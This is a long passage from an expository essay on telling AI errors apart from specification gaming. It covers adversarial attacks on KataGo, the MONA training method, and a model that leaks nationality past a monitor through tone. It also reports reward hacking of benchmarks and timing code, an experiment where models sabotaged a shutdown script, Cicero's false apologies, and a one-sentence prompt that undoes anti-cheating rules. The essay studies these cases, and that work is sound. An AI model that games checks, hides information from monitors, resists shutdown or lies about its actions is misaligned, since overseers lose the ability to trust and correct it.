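The two sets of results are compatible. Larger models contradict themselves less, and in some families a larger share of the mistakes they still make on hard questions are stray ones. That share helps someone who has just seen a failure judge whether it will happen again. It doesn't measure how messy a model's behaviour is overall, for which Graham and colleagues have the better evidence.

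Their paper also points out that answers can vary without any error, because a question may have several reasonable readings or the system may have no preference between the options. In one experiment they describe, models working through a series of problems often sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers later found that the resistance largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The models had probably been resolving an ambiguous instruction in different ways.

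To rule out these causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that were either high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They asked each question 20 times, and another language model sorted the replies into incompatible positions. Replies from ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic models covered the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. The figure was about 2.4 for a version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained to write insecure code and that others have studied as an example of a misaligned AI.

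Asked 20 times to describe itself, that model gave five incompatible identities. Another version, trained on facts matching Adolf Hitler's biography, often claimed to be Hitler, but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" A single reply from such a model can look like evidence of a harmful plan even when repeated questioning suggests confusion. Some of this confusion may come from damage to the model's general abilities, since the insecure-code model also scored 16 percentage points lower than the original on a test of school mathematics.

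### Mistakes that look like good behaviour

An error can also make a system look safer than it is. Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on text versions of grid-world games. In one game, about interruption, a hidden score measures whether the agent resists being shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on this score, about the highest possible, while GPT-5-mini averaged −17.77 and GPT-4.1-mini −45.92. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the Qwen model had learned to accept human control.

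The model had mistaken the letter I, which marks the square where the agent gets interrupted, for an object to collect. It walked straight on to the square, and when the game shut it down, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up". The hidden score rewarded it for not resisting an interruption it hadn't recognised. If the designers had marked the square with a symbol that looked like a trap, the model might have avoided it.

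The researchers found this misunderstanding by reading what the model wrote as it played. They ran 100 games, and the average hardly varied between sets of games, with a standard deviation of only 0.25. Running more games would have made the model look more dependable without exposing the mistake.

Reading the reasoning also helped explain a more ordinary mistake. In another game, some deadly lava is no longer where the agent might expect it. GPT-5-mini had the same aim in two attempts, and in one it went round the lava safely. In the other, it correctly identified the lava but misjudged its own position, so it decided it was level with the gap and moved up while still underneath a lava square.

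A third game is harder to classify. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a small circuit and earns reward for stepping on arrows along the way. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off one arrow, and carried on even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, as with the boat in CoastRunners. But the CoastRunners agent outscored human players, whereas GPT-5-mini's visible reward averaged only 9.43, less than the 24.07 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by completing laps. GPT-5-mini's behaviour was therefore at least partly an error.

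The models had also not been told the aim of the game. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. This suggests that much of its earlier failure came from not knowing the task. But even with the instruction, it did worse than the Thinking version did without it.

### Blind spots in Go programs

Go programs provide the clearest example of an error that recurs as regularly as behaviour caused by a wrong goal. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo was the strongest publicly available program when researchers tested it. It learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Its objective is to win, which is also what its designers want, so a badly chosen reward can't explain its defeats.

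Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker.

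The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human level. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs.

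The formula for bias and variance is misleading here because it would give a program that was trying to lose much the same score as KataGo. If a KataGo win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and each game is treated as another attempt at the same task, KataGo's average result is 0.027. Bias² is then 0.973², or about 0.947, and the variance is only about 0.026, so KataGo's error-incoherence is about 0.03.

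KataGo's predictions show that it was playing to win but had badly misjudged the position. For most of a typical game it estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and it often predicted a loss only one move before the attacker captured the ring of stones. The mistake was regular enough for people to learn to exploit it. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

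More training is the usual remedy for a mistake, and KataGo's developers tried it. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games against the improved program, using a slightly different version of the ring attack.

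Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others:

- The developers kept adding examples of attacks to KataGo's practice games. A new attacker still beat the version from May 2024 in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker beat an earlier version by inducing it to give away two stones for no reason.
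- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of training, each against an attacker adapted to its latest version. The final version could usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. A new one, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing power, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.
- They also trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual kind was to blame. The project's web page *Vision transformer* rates it just short of superhuman. It was vulnerable to the ring attack as well.

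Human players find the various rings similar and about equally easy to deal with. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general concept. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter positions that both sides misjudge.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that alternates layers that process small areas of the board with layers that compare distant points. On positions from 24 of the original attacker's games, this design lowered the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. But KataGo's extra training had also worked against the original attacker, and it failed against a new attacker trained against the improved program.

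## Why the kind is hard to predict beforehand

KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent in games it was about to lose. In March 2016, some human experts made the opposite error when they mistook a winning move by AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, for a bad one.

### Moves that looked like blunders

DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in Seoul. Move 37 of their second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Go players learn from an early age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth.

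Dharna and colleagues present accounts from two people who worked on AlphaGo of one move in a game that the program won. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalled that Go players were so shocked that they thought the program's operator might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching at DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the match. Baker knew both the game and the technology well, but the move surprised him, and he paused before trying to work out why AlphaGo had chosen it. The people in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be.

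The experts' shock showed how unusual the move was, but a terrible move could have been just as unusual.

Poker professionals had a similar experience with Libratus's enormous bets. Players normally see only about a third of an opponent's hands, but Noam Brown's team gave the professionals a daily log of every hand the program had held, and they still lost. Brown judged that the bets were working because he saw how much the professionals struggled with them. A professional with the second-best possible hand might spend five minutes wondering whether the program was bluffing.

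Meta AI's program Diplodocus used a strange strategy in the board game Diplomacy that worked partly because people misjudged it. The program played a version in which players cannot talk to each other. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it built mainly fleets, which are little use for defence and left its western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that most people playing France had a chance to attack but didn't, because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat.

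A baffling move from a strong program can be a mistake, so the program's strength alone is not enough to conclude that the move is probably brilliant. KataGo is far better at Go than any human, but an attacker induced it to make the mistake of giving away two stones for no reason.

### Predicting the result without the moves

People can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, compares the chess champion Garry Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their levels of skill apart, so in any position he would predict the same move from either. But if they play each other, he expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he knows the car will end up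 at the airport even though he can't predict any of the turns.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the term Vingean unpredictability for cases where people can't predict an agent because it is smarter than they are. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that authors face this problem when they imagine an intelligence greater than their own. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as it does by making those moves. Some uncertainty is therefore unavoidable if a system is to do better than the people who built it.

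However, a system doesn't have to be smarter than people to be unpredictable. Arbital points out that a less competent AI can surprise us by searching among options that humans find hard to think about. The Lego arm fits this description, and Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms do too.

Yudkowsky separates the two kinds of unpredictability with a thought experiment in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). Suppose he writes down, for every chess position, how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each possible move, and a machine then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky is exactly as uncertain about the machine's next move as about Kasparov's, but the machine will play much worse because it will sometimes choose a terrible move that he thought unlikely. When Kasparov surprises him, he becomes more confident that Kasparov will win. A reader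 commented that when an opponent moves completely at random, the more surprising the moves are, the more confident you can be of winning.

Equally surprising moves can therefore lead to opposite results. To know which result to expect, an observer needs to know what the player is trying to do and how good the player is at it. An observer of chess knows the goal from the rules, since both players are trying to win. KataGo's defeats by the ring attack show that people can misjudge a player's skill even when they know its goal.

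When a system might backfire, its goal is in doubt too. A reader's comment on "Belief in Intelligence" compares Kasparov to a thermostat. If you set a thermostat to 20 degrees, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. But this prediction depends on the sensor matching the room. If somebody puts a lamp beside the sensor, it may read 20 while the room is cold. Likewise, people who train a capable system on a proxy can predict that it will score well on that proxy, but they can predict a good outcome only if high scores and good outcomes still go together in the situations the system reaches.

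Yampolskiy (2019) notes in *Unpredictability of AI* that people may not know precisely what a real system's overall goal is. Even when the objective is correct, training can give the system a different goal, as it did for the agent that learned to follow an expert around the coloured spheres.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply this point to Move 37 in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper about preventing reward hacking. They argue that the move was very good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. People want a Go program to win, and it is rewarded for winning. If the reward might be wrong, a strategy that people can't understand could be a good one that humans have never discovered, or a bad one that scores well because it leads to unfamiliar situations where the reward is inaccurate. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people can't be relied on to tell which it is, or even to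 notice that they face this question.

### Why designers miss exploits

To judge whether an objective is safe, a designer usually imagines some ways of meeting it and checks that the highest-scoring one is acceptable. The system may then find an option that scores higher and that the designer never considered, which writers on AI safety call an unforeseen maximum. For the delivery company, it was the plan to record parcels as delivered when they left the depot.

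A designer can easily miss an exploit that a system will find, because the system tries far more plans. Suppose that one plan in every 10,000 is an exploit that scores higher than any honest plan. A designer who considers 20 plans chosen at random has about a 0.2 per cent chance of coming across an exploit, while a system that tries 50,000 has about a 99.3 per cent chance.

Real designers and searches don't pick plans at random. A designer who looks for ways to cheat will do better than random choice, but a search that moves towards high scores will also find exploits faster. The calculation applies equally to excellent plans nobody has thought of, so a designer who can't imagine an exploit can't conclude that the system's next surprise will be a good one.

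Designers can add a rule or a monitor for each exploit they think of, but these have the same limitation. Farquhar and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent trained to make a profit using a computer. It discovers that it can earn money by setting up email accounts and sending ransomware. A basic scan of outgoing code would probably catch this, even if nobody had expected it. But if the designers then penalise the agent whenever the scan finds something, it may learn to compress the code so that the scan misses it.

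### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to train agents that doesn't depend on anyone recognising an exploit. They call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes which rewards count when the agent learns what to do at each step:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of *reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps*.
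- MONA favours the action with the highest total of *reward for this step + approval for this step*.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a formula or another AI model. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer rates as likely to help.

In one of their experiments, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, not on how thorough they are, and it counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program. The table uses made-up results to show how this can go wrong.

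| First step | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Write trivial tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the total rewards, so it favours trivial tests. When MONA trains the first step, it compares only the rewards for the tests. These are equal, so the model gains nothing by making the tests trivial, even if the overseer doesn't notice that trivial tests are a problem. But MONA doesn't reward thorough tests more than trivial ones here either.

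The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and told it to act as a bad programmer, so that training could improve it. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, its only test was a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward in training, but the MONA model did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

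### Loans and a blocked camera

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's cash flow pointed to the same decision 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

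The models trained with MONA scored roughly 0.4. Models with ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor detected almost nothing to penalise in their summaries. These models had learned to convey nationality through tone. The researchers compared summaries for two women who each earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and who differed only in that one was Welsh and the other English. The model described these finances as a very low debt-to-income ratio in the Welsh woman's summary, but warned in the English woman's that she had very little disposable income.

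The experiment is good evidence that a monitor can miss hidden information, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes models to hide it. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. If the agent first blocked the camera with a box, it could push both boxes into the hole and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released data for a neural network version of the game. With ordinary training, the agent exploited the camera in 91.5 per cent of games and behaved as intended in 7.7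 per cent. With MONA, it never exploited the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

These results are impressive, but the approval was unusually good. Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from a policy that already performed the task as intended, so the overseer had the right plan before training began. Heath tried replacing this approval with that of a model that had learned to recognise intended behaviour. The best reported result had no reward hacking but only 11.9 per cent intended behaviour. Heath attributes the low figure to much shorter training, so the result doesn't show how much performance MONA loses with a more realistic overseer.

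MONA has no effect on exploits that take only one step. In the programming experiment, for example, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns a stored answer. Designers therefore have to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge each one accurately.

The overseer must also judge a step without seeing where it leads. In the loan experiment, when the researchers based approval on the decisions of a separate, unchanging model, the summaries began to convey nationality again because their tone also influenced that model's decisions. A more knowledgeable overseer wouldn't necessarily help. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if approval came from a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and their prediction would encourage the exploit.

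### The price of approval

An agent trained with MONA can do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step accurately reflects how well an expert would do by taking over from there, the agent will earn at least as much reward as the expert. But a step earns little approval if its benefits depend on a continuation the expert wouldn't find. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA could ever learn to play Move 37, because human experts did not see what it was for. For an agent to learn it with Baker as the overseer, he would have had to approve a move he could not explain.

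None of the three experiments measured this loss. Each gave the agent a chance to cheat over several steps, but none was designed to include an excellent strategy that the overseer couldn't understand.

The loss would be pointless in Go, where people can safely reward winning. MONA makes more sense when people trust neither their measure of the outcome nor their ability to evaluate an agent's steps. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of the time, because they thought people could probably detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They recommended better monitoring first, but expected it to eventually be insufficient.

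### When in doubt, assume it is gaming

A simpler precaution is to tell an AI system to avoid anything that might be an exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested a set of written principles for coding models that includes this precaution. Under these principles, a model that is unsure whether an approach is legitimate or a way of gaming the checks should "assume it is gaming" and follow the specification faithfully instead.

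The model Qwen3.5-27B attempted each of 30 programming tasks twice. The tasks' tests contained deliberate errors, so no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in 27 per cent of attempts without the principles and in 2 per cent when given them. On the original versions of the tasks, which it could solve honestly, its success rate was 75 per cent without the principles and 77 per cent with them.

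The principles clearly reduced cheating, and there is no sign that they made the model worse at ordinary programming. But Meek and colleagues did not test the rule about doubtful cases separately from the others, which included instructions not to hard-code answers and to report impossible tasks. They also didn't measure whether the model gave up any unusual but legitimate solutions. The test results might not reveal this, because a model could replace a brilliant method with a standard one and still pass every test.

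The protection was also easy to undo. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers added a sentence to the user's message saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule against this did not apply.

This rule discourages approaches that the model itself doubts, whereas MONA discourages steps whose value the overseer doesn't see, even if the agent has good reason to be confident in them. The rule could allow something like Move 37 if the model was sure that the move was legitimate, but it would also allow an exploit that the model wrongly believed was acceptable.

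The value of such caution depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. Suppose a doubtful approach would save an hour if it were legitimate and waste nine hours if it were an exploit. Using it makes sense only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be legitimate. Under the rule, the model must act as if the chance were zero. This does little harm in routine programming, where a standard solution is usually available. It would do more harm at the airline desk, where a model following a similar rule might refuse the upgrade route to every passenger, including the one for whom the answer key required it.

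### Is checking easier than inventing?

An optimist could reply that requiring approval need not rule out many good ideas, because people can often recognise a good idea that they could not have had themselves. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they recommend that overseers judge how useful a step is without having to work out the whole plan. They say evaluating a plan is easier in practice than generating and carrying it out, though their experiments do not test this.

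The reply is convincing when everything that matters is in the proposal itself, as with FunSearch's record cap set. Similarly, checking that a program's output is sorted is much easier than devising a new sorting method.

Move 37 was harder to check because its value depended on the rest of the game. An overseer would have had to consider Lee's possible replies, AlphaGo's answers to each, and so on, which is much of the work of finding a good move. Once the game was over, anyone who knew the rules could see who had won, but that was too late for someone deciding whether to allow the move.

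An explanation from the system might make the overseer's job easier. Dharna and colleagues note that models can now explain their reasoning in English, which may help people learn from surprising moves. Farquhar and colleagues would let an agent explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer decides whether to approve it, but they warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. An agent that earns approval for its explanations has an incentive to make them persuasive, whether or not the action is good.

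It also helps to know what to look for. In the loan experiment, the monitor read each summary for references to nationality and found almost none. The researchers exposed the problem by changing only the nationality on each application, which greatly reduced the ordinary model's score. This check is easy to run, but somebody has to suspect that nationality is affecting the decisions before they think to run it.

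## Why the kind is hard to settle afterwards

Once an action is over, people can examine the result and often a record of how the system produced it. This usually makes the action easier to classify, but first verdicts can still be badly wrong, as when experts admired what was actually a bug or rejected correct answers.

### A bug that looked like insight

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Near the end of the first game, the computer was clearly losing. Its 44th move, with a rook, lost at once, and the game ended a move later.

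Foo (2014) interviewed Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, for the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Campbell recalled that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then switched at the last second to a different one. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic behind the move, but a bug had made the program choose it at random.

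In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, Hyatt, a specialist, at first dismissed the story as nonsense. He had suggested that the rook move might have been the best one the program could see, which would have meant it was looking extraordinarily far ahead. Another participant pointed out that Hyatt's suggestion made it easier to believe that Kasparov's team had reached the same false conclusion.

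Hyatt changed his mind when someone quoted *Behind Deep Blue*, a book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue. Hsu writes that the same bug had earlier made a related machine, Deep Blue Jr, give away a pawn in a training game. The bug came from how the program handled its time limits, and a colleague fixed it on the night after Kasparov's win.

The bug's effect on Kasparov is much less certain. Boyd, of the University of Houston, cites the author Nate Silver's argument that the odd rook move badly shook Kasparov's confidence. In the second game, Kasparov resigned in a position he could have drawn. Campbell suspects Kasparov missed the draw because he assumed the computer would never have allowed one, but admits he doesn't know. Kasparov's spokesman told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his later play.

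The spokesman blamed a different surprise. In the second game, Kasparov expected Deep Blue to go after a pawn with its queen, as he thought any computer would. It played a quiet bishop move instead, and he came to suspect that a human had helped it. The program's log, reproduced by Hyatt, gives a more ordinary explanation. Deep Blue ranked the queen move first until it searched one level deeper, when that move's score fell from 55 to 32, below the bishop move's 37. Hyatt's own chess program made the same switch in about half a minute on old hardware.

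Deep Blue baffled the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in two consecutive games, first with a random move and then with a well-calculated one. No one could tell from the board alone which move was random. The engineers could tell because they had access to the program and its records, which Kasparov did not have during the match.

### A success rate of 40 per cent

A high score can also mislead the people who built the system. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Martin Klissarov and his team trained to find the Oracle, a character in the dungeon game NetHack who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed to reach her. The team's agent was rewarded by a model based on a language model's assessments of progress in the game, and it succeeded in an unprecedented 40 per cent of attempts.

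The researchers then examined the agent's behaviour and found that it never went near the Oracle. It stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. This made its character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen took on a new random appearance at each step. Often, a monster next to the agent would eventually look like the Oracle. The program that checked for success looked only for her symbol beside the agent, so it recorded a win.

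This was specification gaming, but no one could have known that from the size of the score. The researchers suspect that earlier agents missed the trick because they explored the game less thoroughly. An agent that explored better might also have reached the real Oracle more often, so either a breakthrough or a new exploit could be expected to produce an unprecedented score.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar reversal in StarCraft II. Rewards were rising, so researchers assumed that their agents were learning to win small battles. Instead, the agents had learned to move their units out of the area where they could control them. This handed the units to the game's built-in player, which was fairly good at fighting.

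An outsider overturned one of the best-known claims of this kind. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels (small programs that run calculations on graphics chips). The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than existing ones. A Twitter user examined some of them and found that the system had cheated. Sakana AI acknowledged in a statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

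This kind of system can still produce useful speed-ups without exploiting loopholes. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, reports results for one such system on 200 standard tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, or 1.49 times after the team excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some individual kernels had shown fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of the cheating, but much of the apparent gain came from loopholes.

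A practical warning sign is a score that rises on one test and no others. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a weekend at the AI company Poolside when a model in training jumped 20 per cent on a programming test, to about 64 per cent. That would have put it at the top of the public ranking, ahead of much bigger models. Its scores on other tests did not jump, so the team suspected an exploit and soon found one. The test environments still contained the software's version history, a record of past changes that can include the repair an agent is supposed to write.

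Loopholes like these are common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five tests for agents and found that leading models could hack 323 of them, or 16 per cent, given only the task description. A model may still solve a hackable task honestly, so this doesn't mean that 16 per cent of passes were fake. But a pass on one of those tasks doesn't show that the agent did the work.

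### When the experts are wrong

Mario Krenn's ten-dimensional entangled state, which he had thought impossible, shows how an expert can be too sceptical. He had given his program two crystals and expected each to produce one pair of photons with three possible colour combinations, so he calculated a limit of 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. But in the program's arrangement, either the first crystal produces all four photons or the second does, and the quantum state includes both possibilities. The photons' origin then becomes one more property that can be entangled.

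Krenn would have had good reason to suspect a fault in his simulator, because a fault could have produced the same seemingly impossible answer. He and his colleagues settled the matter by working out how the arrangement worked, which let them extend it to many other cases by hand. They later found a link with graph theory, the mathematics of networks, and several laboratories have since observed some of the effects it predicts.

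Answer keys can be wrong for the same reason, since experts write them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right. The researchers had originally marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the model's answers turned out to be correct.

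Without web access, the model failed three more problems, two of which it had wrongly rejected as impossible to solve. Anyone who had come to trust the model over the question because of the corrected answer keys would have been misled by those two rejections.

A larger audit found the same problem in published tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt. In three of the tests, 148 of the 152 cases turned out to be faults in the question, the reference answer or the automatic grader, and only four were the model's mistakes. In one case, the grader gave the model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the reference answer, (√6/18)P.

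The figure of 148 out of 152 can't be applied to all of the model's mistakes, because it covers only questions that the model "failed" on every attempt. A strong model will usually answer a sound question correctly at least once, so choosing questions this way tends to pick out faulty ones. On another test, HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent after the physicists removed bad questions and the researchers corrected the grading, but about a fifth of its attempts were still wrong. The audit does show a weakness in using repeated sampling to diagnose errors. The same "wrong" answer on every attempt looks like a consistent fault in the model, but in this audit the cause was usually faulty marking.

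Audits like this can also make a system look better than it is. They start from disagreements between the model and the answer key, so they rarely catch cases where both are wrong in the same way. The physicists could also see the model's responses, and a fluent answer may make a question look more ambiguous than it is. A fairer audit would also recheck some of the answers marked correct, without telling the reviewers which answers those were.

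### Good results from bad decisions

If Silver is right, the bug in Deep Blue helped IBM win the match, but that would not make the random move a good idea. People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result once they know the result.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more favourably when it turns out well. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 by asking students to evaluate a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. Students rated the decision more favourably when they were told the patient lived than when they were told the patient died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases. In the same series of experiments, most students who were asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings thought they should not.

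Hindsight bias distorts judgements of likelihood rather than quality. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes was given the events described. Readers who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance on average. Those who had read that the British won put the chance at more than half. The effect also appeared when he told readers that one of the other outcomes had occurred.

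Both biases affect how people judge AI systems. Suppose an agent installs an untested update on a company's server because this saves ten minutes. The update has a one-in-50 chance of putting the server out of action for two days, or 2,880 minutes. The expected loss is 2,880 ÷ 50 = 57.6 minutes, so this is a bad decision. But 49 times out of 50, the reviewer will see a working server and ten minutes saved, and may record the update as a clever shortcut. In the remaining case, the reviewer will see a two-day outage and may think the risk was obvious.

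A good decision can also lead to a bad result. The Diplomacy expert Markus Zijlstra thinks experienced players could improve their average results by copying the risky opening that Meta's program Diplodocus plays as Germany. He still doesn't play it in full, because he hates the thought of losing a game he would otherwise have done well in. If France had attacked and ruined one of the program's games, that loss alone would have been little evidence against the opening.

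To judge a decision fairly, a reviewer has to reconstruct what the system could have known when it acted and estimate what would usually follow. With software, the reviewer can sometimes do better by restoring the original situation and running it many times, which gives a range of outcomes instead of only the one that occurred. This requires a realistic copy of the system's surroundings, and it doesn't show which outcomes people wanted.

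### Whether judges agree

Using several reviewers, or AI models that can read thousands of records cheaply, can guard against one reviewer's mistakes, but the judges need to be looking for the same thing. Two careful judges can agree on everything an agent did and still disagree about what the designer intended, as people did over the airline upgrade. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating by coding agents, found explicit reward hacking by two of three agents but misaligned behaviour by all three, a difference that a yes-or-no label would have hidden.

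Boundary cases are not rare. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another test of kernels, rejected 589 submissions as exploits, or 14.5 per cent of the total. In 134 of the kernels, the agent had overridden the functions that measured running time, which is clearly cheating. But the most common exploit, found in 259 kernels, was to calculate with less precise numbers and then convert the result back to the required format. Engineers often reduce precision on purpose to save time when small errors don't matter. It was an exploit here because the test required full precision. Lange and colleagues similarly count removing redundant operations as a way to cheat, though a good optimiser is supposed to do this in ordinary programming.

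Judging whether a kernel is correct should be easier than judging whether it is a cheat, because correctness doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Even so, the AI judges that Lange and colleagues built were far from perfect. They were right about 82 per cent of the time when looking for compilation errors, 80 per cent for memory errors and 73 per cent for numerical errors. The researchers had tuned each judge on a set of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, so guessing would have been right about half the time. A common way to allow for this is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

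kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the compilation judge this gives (0.82 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.64, and for the numerical judge 0.46.

Such a judge would be worse at detecting cheating, because most submissions are honest. Suppose that 145 of 1,000 submissions are exploits, roughly the proportion in *SOL-ExecBench*, and that a judge is right 82 per cent of the time on both exploits and honest submissions. It will catch 119 exploits but also flag 154 honest submissions, so more than half of the submissions it flags will be honest. A useless judge that called every submission honest would be right 85.5 per cent of the time. An AI judge's rate of agreement with people is therefore of little use without the proportion of exploits.

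Judges can also agree because the same thing has misled them all. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand that was trained to grasp objects using the verdicts of people watching on a screen. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Ten people watching the same video might all have made the same mistake, so a second camera angle would have been more useful than a second judge. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

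### The system's own account

Asking a system why it did something sometimes works badly, because a system that generates text can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Meta's program Cicero plays the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate in writing. Its designers had trained it to keep its messages consistent with its plans. When it was about to do something an ally would resent, an honest message would have given the plan away, so it sent none. Afterwards it would often apologise and falsely say that it hadn't seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra thinks the program produced this excuse because people in its training data often give it after a silence. If so, the apology doesn't help explain why the program had gone quiet.

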